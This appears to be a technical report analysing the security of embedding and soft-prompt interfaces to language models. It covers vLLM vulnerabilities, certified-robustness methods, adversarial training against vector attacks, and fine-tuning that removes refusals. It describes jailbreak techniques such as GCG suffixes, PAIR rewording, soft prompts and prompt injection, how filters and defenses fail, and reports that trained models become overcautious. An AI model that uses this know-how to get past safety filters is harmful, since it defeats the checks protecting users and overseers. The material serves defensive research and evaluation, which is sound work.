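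The other checks work less well for images and audio. File formats already limit pixel values and file size, but attacks succeed within those limits. Measuring distance from the embedding matrix would not help, because ordinary pictures also produce vectors far from any word's embedding. Testing in advance would work if a customer reuses the same picture, as with the trained images of Chudoba and colleagues, but not if every request contains a new photograph.

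Moderators can learn more from looking at a picture or listening to a recording than from reading a list of numbers. They would notice an image of static or a harmful request written in large letters. But they could easily miss a change of a few brightness levels in an ordinary photograph, so a provider that accepts images already has some inputs it can't fully inspect.

### Faults in vLLM's embedding interface

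An embedding interface can also endanger the server, even if the model behaves perfectly, because the server has to unpack files from untrusted users. This has caused security problems in vLLM.

vLLM receives vectors as a file in the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. PyTorch allows a sparse format, which lists only the nonzero numbers and the position of each. To use such a file, the server writes every number to its position in a full array. If the file gives a position outside the array, the server may overwrite memory that holds something else. PyTorch can check the positions first, but it leaves this check off by default.

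NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, from the US government's software vulnerability database, describes the first fault, published in November 2025. vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 did not check the file properly. A malformed file could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) says that anyone with access to the interface could exploit the fault. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates it as important partly because an attacker did not have to log in.

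The first fix turned the feature off by default. A January advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called that insufficient because anyone who turned the feature back on was still exposed. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. The advisory rated the remaining fault's severity 8.8 out of 10, assuming that attackers might read or alter data as well as crash the server. The US standards agency's later assessment, in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, counted only the loss of service.

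NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) describes a gap later found in the check. PyTorch has one on-off switch for the check, shared by everything running in the same process. vLLM turned the switch on, loaded a file, and then restored the earlier setting. When a request contained several sets of vectors, vLLM loaded them at the same time, so finishing one could turn off the check while another was still loading, and a malformed file could get through. The fault affected vLLM versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0 and had a medium severity score of 6.3. MITRE's *CVE-2026-73557* listed no known exploitation on August 13, 2026, the day NVD published its record.

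Another fault, published in July 2026, did not require a malformed file, so an honest customer could have triggered it by accident. From version 0.12.0 until 0.24.0, a request containing only vectors could shut down the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, a way of encoding positions that some image and video models use (OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026)).

vLLM's developers fixed all these faults with ordinary changes to the software. A provider could avoid the sparse-format faults altogether by accepting only a plain list of numbers of a fixed length. Neither measure would stop a jailbreak, because a soft prompt that removes refusals can be a perfectly valid file.

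## What can be proved about each kind of input

Even 10,000 tests of a soft prompt can miss a behavior that only a secret phrase triggers. A certificate would cover every input in a stated set, tested or not. Certificates exist for text, images and sound, but they cover only small sets of inputs, either those close to some original or those an attacker could make by adding or changing a few tokens.

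### Randomized smoothing

For continuous inputs, the main method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The method replaces a single run of an image classifier *f* with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image *x*.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value in each copy.
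3. Run *f* on each noisy copy.
4. Return the most common answer.

Let *p*_A be the probability that *f* gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then returns the same answer for every image whose distance from *x* is less than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Color values run from 0 to 1, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

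The proof works because an attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, among all those with the same *p*_A, would suffer most from this shift. With two classes, the worst one reduces the probability of the original answer to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.3 at worst reduces the probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and a change of 0.64 at worst reduces it to 0.5, where the vote may flip. Nobody can prove a larger radius from *p*_A and *p*_B alone. The proof assumes nothing about how *f* works, so it applies to networks of any size. In practice, *p*_A must be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

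The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best σ for each radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified (%) | Correct without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

These radii are small compared with the changes made in real attacks. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and changing each by 2 levels out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 3. The attacks on commercial models changed values by up to 16 levels, which could move an image of that size a distance of 24.

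### From labels to replies

A chat model writes text instead of choosing a label, so its replies must be labeled before the vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for LLaVA 1.6 in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. They added noise to the image, kept the text fixed, and had a second model label each reply as harmful or harmless. The vote is then between two classes, and the formula gives a radius around the image within which the majority of replies stays harmless.

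This certificate covers only the majority of replies. At *p*_A = 0.9, one noisy copy in ten may still produce a harmful reply, and near the edge of the radius almost half may. A provider would still have to choose which reply to send and rely on the judge model to screen it.

Seferis and colleagues also prove that the radius stays valid if the judge makes mistakes, as long as it is wrong less than half the time, but the proof assumes that the judge is wrong equally often on harmful and harmless replies. Suppose 70 percent of the replies are harmful, and the judge misses 40 percent of those but never mislabels a harmless one. It would then label 58 percent of all replies harmless, and the vote would certify a model that usually misbehaves.

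Each certificate applies to one fixed text, so a new question needs a new certificate. Computing one with 1,000 noisy copies took about 38 seconds on four graphics processors. Using 100 copies cut the time to 2.8 seconds but gave a certified radius about 60 percent as large. For one harmful request, there was nothing to certify because the model mostly complied.

Another approach certifies the vision encoder instead of the reply. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of an image and proves that the averaged output of an attacked image keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original output. With σ = 0.5 and an added network that removes noise, the average certified radius was 0.46 for CLIP and 0.51 for SigLIP 2, two widely used encoders. The guarantee is useful for classifying images or matching them to captions.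 It does not prevent harmful text, because a cosine similarity of 0.5 allows an angle of 60 degrees, and the adjusted-request attack jailbroke models with vectors that had hardly moved.

Smoothing also works when a model turns its input into tokens, because the rounding step can count as part of *f*. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, added noise to a speech model's vectors just before quantization. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the certified radius could not exceed 0.616, even if every copy gave the same answer. They estimate that this covers only disturbances about 26 decibels below the threshold of hearing. Their strongest attacks reached that threshold, with about 20 times the amplitude of those disturbances.

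The version recommended for use drops the vote, so it has no certificate. Training with noise cut that version's jailbreak rate from 76.2 to 9.1 percent. That last figure may be too low, because the attacks relied on the straight-through estimator, which badly underestimated how vulnerable audio codecs were in tests by Prescott and colleagues.

### Erase-and-check

Tokens have no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, but they can be deleted. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses deletion in a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

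Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request *P* and adds a suffix of up to *d* tokens. The procedure deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*. One of these deletions leaves exactly *P*. If the filter flags *P* by itself, the procedure must block the longer prompt, whatever the suffix contains.

The guaranteed detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without a suffix. Llama 2, used as a filter, flagged 92 percent of the AdvBench requests, so the procedure provably catches at least 92 percent of them whatever suffix of up to *d* tokens is added. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for this task, flagged all 120 test requests. Without the deletions, GCG got every harmful request past DistilBERT with a suffix of only 12 tokens.

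The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table counts the shortened versions of a 50-token prompt when *d* is 20.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | What the procedure deletes | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1, 2, … 20 tokens | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 neighboring tokens | 810 |
| Scattered through the prompt | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 114 trillion |

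For a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of versions grows in proportion to *d* for suffixes, roughly as (*nd*)ᵏ for *k* separate blocks, and roughly as *n*ᵈ for scattered tokens. DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to cover just six added tokens when they were scattered.

Each extra check adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 810 checks would block more than half of all harmless prompts. The measured rates were much lower. For suffixes, Llama 2 wrongly blocked up to 3 percent of harmless prompts and DistilBERT up to 2 percent. For blocks anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2 wrongly blocked noticeably more as *d* grew, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still blocked under 2 percent at 30 tokens, probably because its training had included shortened harmless prompts.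 ChatGPT wrote all the harmless prompts in these tests, and real users' prompts may be harder to classify.

### Certificates against changed tokens

An attacker can also replace tokens in the request. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* bounds how well defenses withstand this. Successful attacks give an upper bound on a defense's robustness, and certificates prove a lower bound.

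Chen and colleagues tested four defenses that involve no randomness, including a filter for unnatural text and added safety reminders. When an attack program optimized its prompts against the whole defended system, three chat models refused at most 2 percent of 50 harmful requests. When the program optimized its prompts against only the undefended model, the defended models refused 70 to 100 percent.

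For the certificates, they smoothed a harmfulness detector by randomly masking or replacing tokens. Masking gives the simplest formula. Suppose the defense hides each token with probability β and the attacker has changed *d* tokens. The chance that the mask hides all *d* is βᵈ, and in that case the detector sees the same text as it would have without the attack. If it flags masked copies of the original with probability *p*_A, it flags masked copies of the attacked text with probability at least

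*p*_A − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, βᵈ is 0.01, so the detector must flag more than 99 percent of the masked copies of the original for the formula to guarantee anything. With three changed tokens, it must flag more than 99.9 percent.

With random replacement, a detector built on GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 changed tokens on AdvBench. This is close to the useful limit, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. By the researchers' count, the largest number of changes that always leaves an AdvBench request harmful averages 2.12.

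They also report 6.41 tokens for a Llama 3 detector in what they call a suffix setting. They added a long stretch of padding to each request, and the figure counts only replacements in the padding and in any part of the request after its first ten tokens, so it does not mean that the detector withstands any six-token suffix. Their certificates do not cover inserted or deleted tokens.

All these figures depend on a very cautious rule that blocks a prompt if the detector flags more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Raising that threshold to one in ten reduced the average certificate to zero in the rechecked cases.

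Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply a similar idea to Llama 3 itself. They randomly remove tokens from the part of the prompt an attacker can change, keep the structural part intact, and retrain the model to handle the missing tokens. Their certificate holds only if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of tokens. In tests against particular attacks, the attack success rate fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, but this result is not part of the proof.

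An older certificate for SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters, assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but an attack designed to survive changed characters could violate it too.

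### Why a finite vocabulary helps so little

Since text comes from a finite list, a provider could in principle test every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257 one-token suffixes and about 2.5 billion two-token suffixes for a single request. For 20 tokens, the number is

50,257²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A billion computers that each tested a billion suffixes a second would need more than 10⁶⁸ years to test them all. Images and stored vectors also have finitely many possible values, so finiteness doesn't distinguish discrete inputs from continuous ones.

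The token certificates avoid this enumeration. Erase-and-check covers all 10⁹⁴ suffixes with 20 deletions because it ignores what the deleted tokens were. The masking formula does not include the vocabulary size, and it would still hold if the attacker could put any vector at the changed positions. These proofs are possible because there is a limit on how many positions the attacker controls.

### Text and images together

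A provider that accepts both text and images can't simply combine a text certificate with an image certificate. Each certificate holds only if the other input is unchanged. An attacker who changes both can exceed the model's safety margin even when each change is within its certified limit.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate and tests it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, using memes whose text and picture are each safe alone but hateful together. The filter processes noisy copies of both parts at once. The table gives averages for 100 memes, excluding those for which no method could certify anything.

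| Certificate | Image radius | Suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint image radius assumes one added token. In that case, certifying both inputs together seems to weaken the guarantee very little. The guarantee weakens more when the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the text, where the average number of tokens covered falls from 1.02 with the text-only certificate to 0.33 with the joint one.

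The large image radii come mostly from the blocking threshold of one in 22,000, which Chen and colleagues also used. With σ = 1 and a filter that flags half of the noisy copies, this threshold gives a radius of 3.9, while an ordinary majority vote would give zero. Even so, the filter had almost no certified accuracy once the attacker could add five tokens, and GCG normally uses 20. Each certificate took about 500 seconds on one graphics processor.

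### Free prompts and soft prompts

All of these certificates require an original input that the classifier or filter already handles correctly, which a malicious user writing a prompt from scratch doesn't provide. If the filter misses a harmful request in some unusual wording, deleting tokens may never produce a version it recognizes. If a user uploads an image of static that makes the model comply, smoothing can only certify that similar images also make it comply. Image certificates are therefore mainly useful against third parties who make small changes to an innocent picture.

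A proof for every possible prompt would also need an exact definition of a harmful reply. Existing certificates use another model's judgment instead, and that model can be wrong.

A customer who supplies soft prompts can choose vectors outside any finite radius. A provider could limit the distance, but attacks can succeed within a very small one. The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* typically got the model to begin with an agreeable response without changing any entry by more than 0.009. For one vector of 4,096 entries, that is a distance of at most 0.58. To certify that distance at *p*_A = 0.9, the provider would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to every entry, 50 times the largest change the attacker made.

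Noise on that scale would probably turn the model's replies into gibberish, and the attack by Dubey and colleagues worked by adding smaller amounts of noise. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) nevertheless proposes this kind of noise as a defense, "analogous to randomized smoothing". A provider that tried it would need to check that the noise does not itself cause harmful replies.

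### What a provider would lose

A provider that starts accepting vectors can keep part of the erase-and-check guarantee. If a customer attaches 20 vectors to a typed request, the provider knows which positions hold them, so it can delete them all and run the filter on the text. This takes one extra check and blocks any request whose text the filter would catch on its own, whatever the vectors contain. The same check works for a typed request with an image.

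The provider would lose this protection when the harmful part of the request is in the vectors. A single vector can make a model reproduce more than a thousand tokens of chosen text, so the typed text might be only "Please answer". Deleting the vectors would then leave nothing harmful for the filter to find. With images, the text and picture may be harmful only in combination, so the provider would need a joint certificate, which has small limits. Masking does not solve the problem either, because with β = 0.1 the chance that the mask hides all 20 vectors is 10⁻²⁰.

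Text-only providers never had a guarantee for harmful requests that their filter misses. The Llama 2 filter missed 8 percent of the AdvBench requests even when they were plainly worded, and a user can reword a request or write it in code. Chen and colleagues caution that their certificates apply to a particular detector and do not prove that a whole chat service is safe.

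## Whether training against vector attacks protects against text attacks

Since certificates cover so little, developers mostly rely on training to make a whole model resist attacks. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly attacks the model as it trains, and the model learns to refuse the attacks the program finds. This is very slow with text attacks because they take long to find. Vector attacks are quick to find, which helps attackers but also lets developers train against them faster. That training protects against text attacks only if a model that learns to resist vector attacks also resists text attacks.

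### The training objective

Let *x* be a harmful request, *E*(*x*) its embeddings, *h* a harmful reply, *r* a refusal and θ the model's weights. Each training step begins with an inner search for the small change to the embeddings that makes the harmful reply most likely:

δ\* = the δ for which log p_θ(*h* | *E*(*x*) + δ) is largest, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε at every position *i*

An outer update then changes the weights to reduce

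−log p_θ(*r* | *E*(*x*) + δ\*) + log p_θ(*h* | *E*(*x*) + δ\*) − log p_θ(*a* | *q*)

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalizes the harmful reply. In the third, *q* is a harmless question and *a* is a good answer to it. Without that term, the model may learn to refuse everything.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used ten gradient steps for the inner search and set ε to between 5 and 10 percent of the average length of a token embedding. The refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

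### The first results

Xhonneux and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model to find one attack, while their vector search needed 10 of each. Over the whole training, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes.

"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters against vector attacks, then tested them with text attacks not used in training. Average robustness improved considerably on every model. One of the test attacks was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. Against Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded on 10 percent of requests after vector training and 40 percent after R2D2, which trains against text attacks. PAIR still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral after the standard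 version of vector training, but a variant made Phi-3-mini resist every attack tested. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same requests without the vector attacks did not make it more robust, so the improvement seems to depend on the attacks.

Some of this robustness may be superficial. The training requests were mostly commands, and the trained models tended to refuse commands and accept polite questions, whether harmful or not. The R2D2 model, for example, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

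Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggested using vector attacks as a low-compute test of robustness to text attacks. However, their reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all from versions of Gemma.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the embeddings to the vectors inside the network. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), the attacker only tried to push the model away from good behavior. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker a specific harmful reply to aim for. They attacked four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the attack at each layer, and combined this with attacks on the embeddings.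 The table gives attack success rates in percent on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with vector attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun for the model | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

Refusal training without any attacks accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. It seems to have made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the version with vector attacks helped there. General ability fell slightly, with scores on a broad knowledge test dropping from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

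On Llama 2, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The second figure is a better guide to what a developer would save.

### Why the subset argument does not settle the matter

A model that was safe on every sequence of *n* vectors would also be safe on every text of *n* tokens, because *W*(*T*) ≤ *W*(*V*). But this training covers only small balls around the embeddings of known harmful requests, which are a tiny part of *V*.

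If two token embeddings have length 1 and the angle between them is φ, the distance between them is 2 sin(φ/2). With ε = 0.05, swapping one for the other stays inside the ball only if φ is below about 2.9 degrees, so the two embeddings would need to be almost identical. A ball that small will usually contain only one text, the original request. GCG also appends 20 tokens to the request, but the ball contains only inputs with the same number of tokens as the original.

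The training doesn't guarantee robustness even inside the ball, since ten gradient steps may miss the worst point. If a trained model resists GCG, it must have learned something from slightly altered requests that also applies to quite different texts. We can only find out how well this generalizes through experiments.

A larger ε would cover more texts. However, when Xhonneux and colleagues tried values up to 0.3 on Gemma, larger values made the model less useful as well as more robust. Some of their settings produced a model that resisted attacks well but had become useless.

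### A theorem about linear transformers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why training against vector attacks helps against text attacks. They studied a linear transformer, a one-layer network whose attention omits the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt contains *N* examples, each a vector *x*ᵢ with a number *y*ᵢ = *w* · *x*ᵢ. The network must infer the hidden rule *w* from the examples and predict the number for a new vector.

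An embedding matrix *W* first turns each *x*ᵢ into *Wx*ᵢ. During training, the attacker can move each *Wx*ᵢ by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead moves the last *M* of the original *x*ᵢ by up to ρ, which plays the part of a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang proved that, apart from constant factors, the expected squared error under this attack is at most

(1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) · Σᵢσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

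The σᵢ are the singular values of *W*, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers the limit on the error from changes to the input. The limit is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small.

A small ε has little effect. If σ_min is 1 and the singular values stay the same, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 lowers the fraction by about six parts in a million, while raising it to 1 halves the fraction. A real model's embeddings have a different scale, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. An upper limit on the error can also fall without the error changing.

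The trained network may be robust for a less welcome reason. In its formula, if *W* stays fixed and ε becomes very large, every prediction shrinks toward zero. The attacker then has no influence because the predictions no longer depend on the network's examples, much as a chat model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request.

A real language model differs greatly from this setting. It has many nonlinear layers, and its attacker chooses whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary and wants a particular harmful reply rather than a large numerical error. The proof also replaces the training objective with a simpler upper bound and assumes particular starting weights. Language models do satisfy the assumption that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, if each token counts as a vector as long as the vocabulary.

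### Six models and six attacks

Fu and Wang also trained six real models with ε = 0.05 and tested them against six attacks, four that add tokens and two that reword the request. Vector training lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The table gives percentages for two of the attacks. The last two columns show how often, on harmless requests, a judge model chose the tested model's answer over an older OpenAI model's.

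| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | Answers preferred, before | Answers preferred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 64.4 | 7.8 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
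| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

This is good evidence that the training protects against text attacks, but the trained models also gave worse answers. Mistral had the largest proportional drop in GCG's success rate and also lost the most quality, so some of its apparent robustness may come from a general loss of ability.

Because of the theorem, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of the singular values, β Σᵢ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is their average. With the penalty, judges preferred Vicuna's answers 65 percent of the time, up from 37 percent, but PAIR's success rate doubled to 16 percent. On Llama 3.1, the preference rate fell from 46 to 30 percent with the penalty.

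These results provide little evidence for or against the theorem. The version with the penalty also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and that change alone could explain Vicuna's better answers. Changing β from 0.2 to 1 made no consistent difference. Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so they did not test the prediction that a larger ε gives more protection.

### Suffixes and rewording

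Text attacks can be strings of odd tokens or ordinary sentences that reword a request. *MIXAT* (2025) shows that training against vector attacks protects much better against the odd tokens than against the rewordings. Its method rewords a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for the worst vectors within ε of the reworded version. Half of the training batches use reworded requests and the rest use plain ones.

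The table gives success rates in percent on 40 harmful requests. "Any" counts a request as a success if at least one of seven tests succeeded on it. One of those tests is simply asking.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, any | Qwen2.5 14B, GCG | Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR | Qwen2.5 14B, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Vectors only | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 5.0 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
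| Rewording only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Vectors around reworded requests | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Training against vector attacks stopped most GCG attacks but hardly any PAIR attacks. Training on reworded requests had roughly the opposite effect. This is probably because GCG leaves the original request in place, while rewording moves the whole request far outside the ball. The combined method puts balls around many wordings.

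The combined method also did better than alternating between the two kinds of attack. On Llama 3, it left 25 percent of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 37.5 percent for alternating. Adding some GCG suffixes to it lowered its share to 15 percent but raised the estimated training cost from about $8 to $64.

All of this training made the models overcautious. The original Llama 3 complied with 98 percent of 250 harmless requests meant to look suspicious. That fell to 48 percent after vector training and 40 percent after the combined training.

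The two sets of PAIR results on Zephyr contradict each other. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a success rate of 10 percent after vector training and 40 percent after R2D2. *MIXAT* tested the published versions of those models and reports 42.5 percent after vector training and 7.5 percent after R2D2. Each test used only 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The groups probably ran the attack or formatted the prompts differently, so a single PAIR success rate is weak evidence of a model's robustness.

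A newer method, described in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the vector attack unchanged but gives more weight to the requests on which it does the most damage. Each request's weight is roughly proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a small τ concentrates training on the hardest cases. On Mistral, this cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1 to 20.6 percent for one form of vector training and from 10.0 to about 5.7 percent for another. One version reduced the average to zero on Llama 3, but the model then handled only 65 percent of simple harmless requests properly. The four attacks did not include PAIR, the kind of attack that vector training handled worst in *MIXAT*.

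### A negative result on prompt injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried vector training against a different problem, prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in a document or web page. The model should ignore that instruction and carry on with the user's task. They started from Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model on fixed, simple injections written as text.

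They added ten free vectors to this, which started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Before each update to the model, five or ten gradient steps adjusted the vectors to make the model more likely to obey the injection. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Position of the vectors | Gradient steps | Injections obeyed | MMLU-Pro |
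|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text | – | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Text and vectors | Random places in the injection | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Text and vectors | Random places in the injection | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Text and vectors | Between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Text and vectors | Between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Text and vectors | End of the injection | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
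| Text and vectors | End of the injection | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

Every version with vectors did slightly worse than fixed text alone. More gradient steps helped in all three positions but damaged the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues gave up on vectors and trained on text attacks instead.

The test behind these figures was weak, however. It inserted instructions in six fixed ways, similar to those in the fixed-text training, which gave the fixed-text version an advantage. When attackers could adapt their injections to the model, that version obeyed between 85 and 95 percent of them. Chen and colleagues report no such test for the versions trained with vectors, so a model that obeyed 4.4 percent of simple injections might have resisted adaptive ones better than the model that obeyed 1.8 percent, or it might have done just as badly.

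Training on strong text attacks clearly helped. For every training example, a language model proposed injections and improved them over 240 attempts. Training on these injections cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1 to 29.2 percent, and a new loss function cut it further to 12.3 percent. The run took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, but the resulting injections were also useful for training a larger model. That model resisted every attempt to hijack it with instructions written on images, even though its defensive training had used only text. Those images contained readable words, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks that make tiny changes to pixels.

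### Possible reasons for the disagreement

These results can all be correct because the experiments differ in several ways. The most important difference may be what they compare vector training with. Xhonneux and colleagues and Fu and Wang mainly compare it with no adversarial training, and it usually does better. Chen and colleagues test whether adding vectors improves on training with text injections, on a test to which the text training was already well suited.

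Refusing harmful requests and ignoring injected instructions are also different tasks. A model can often recognize a harmful request from its content and give the same short refusal every time. An injected instruction may be harmless, such as a request for an anagram, and the model has to ignore it because of where it appears while still completing the user's task. Training on small changes to embeddings may teach a model to recognize harmful content more reliably without teaching it which part of the prompt to obey.

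The vector attacks that Chen and colleagues used to train against prompt injection may also have been too weak to teach the model much. They added new vectors and mention no distance limit, but their optimizer could change each number by only about 0.0005 per step, or 0.005 over ten steps. The jailbreaks of Schwinn and colleagues took nine steps of 0.001. Xhonneux and colleagues moved the embeddings of the request itself and limited the distance. Weak training attacks would fit the improvement from five steps to ten, but the loss of ability at ten steps suggests that stronger attacks would cause other problems.

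A fairer test would run the same adaptive text attacks on the models that Chen and colleagues trained with vectors. A second would vary ε and the number of steps on both tasks. Until someone runs these tests, the negative result is a reason to doubt that vector training helps against prompt injection, but it doesn't undermine the gains against GCG.

### Vectors with no distance limit

An embedding interface would expose a model to vectors far outside the balls used in training. The evidence is scarce, but it suggests that existing defenses do not stop attacks that use such vectors. Xhonneux and colleagues report in an appendix that a vector attack with no distance limit broke all their trained models. Such an attack also broke circuit breakers, the defense that had worked on Chameleon. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* adds that this vulnerability is not unique to circuit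 breakers and advises caution about any claim of high robustness to unlimited vector attacks.

The training should help more against attacks that stay close to the original request, such as the adjusted embeddings of Li and colleagues, but none of these papers tests it against that attack. A provider could not make its model safe just by rejecting vectors more than ε from every token. The training covers small changes to the harmful requests in its dataset, but a customer could add 20 new vectors, each close to some token, to a request the model never saw in training.

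## Forms of access a provider could offer

No training method or certificate makes a model safe against arbitrary input vectors, so the risk depends largely on who may send them and what the provider can check first. A provider could accept only text, train soft prompts from a customer's data, let customers upload vectors that it tests before use, give vector access to vetted safety researchers, or accept any vectors from anyone. Some providers already sell fine-tuning, which lets customers change a model's behavior far more than text prompts do, so each option should be compared with fine-tuning as well as with text-only access.

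### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They uploaded example conversations, OpenAI trained the model on them, and GPT-4 then scored the fine-tuned model's replies to 330 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that received the worst score. For the last column, they mixed examples of refusals into the training data.

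| Training data | Before | After | After, with refusals mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 23.0 |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0.0 | 87.3 | 13.0 |
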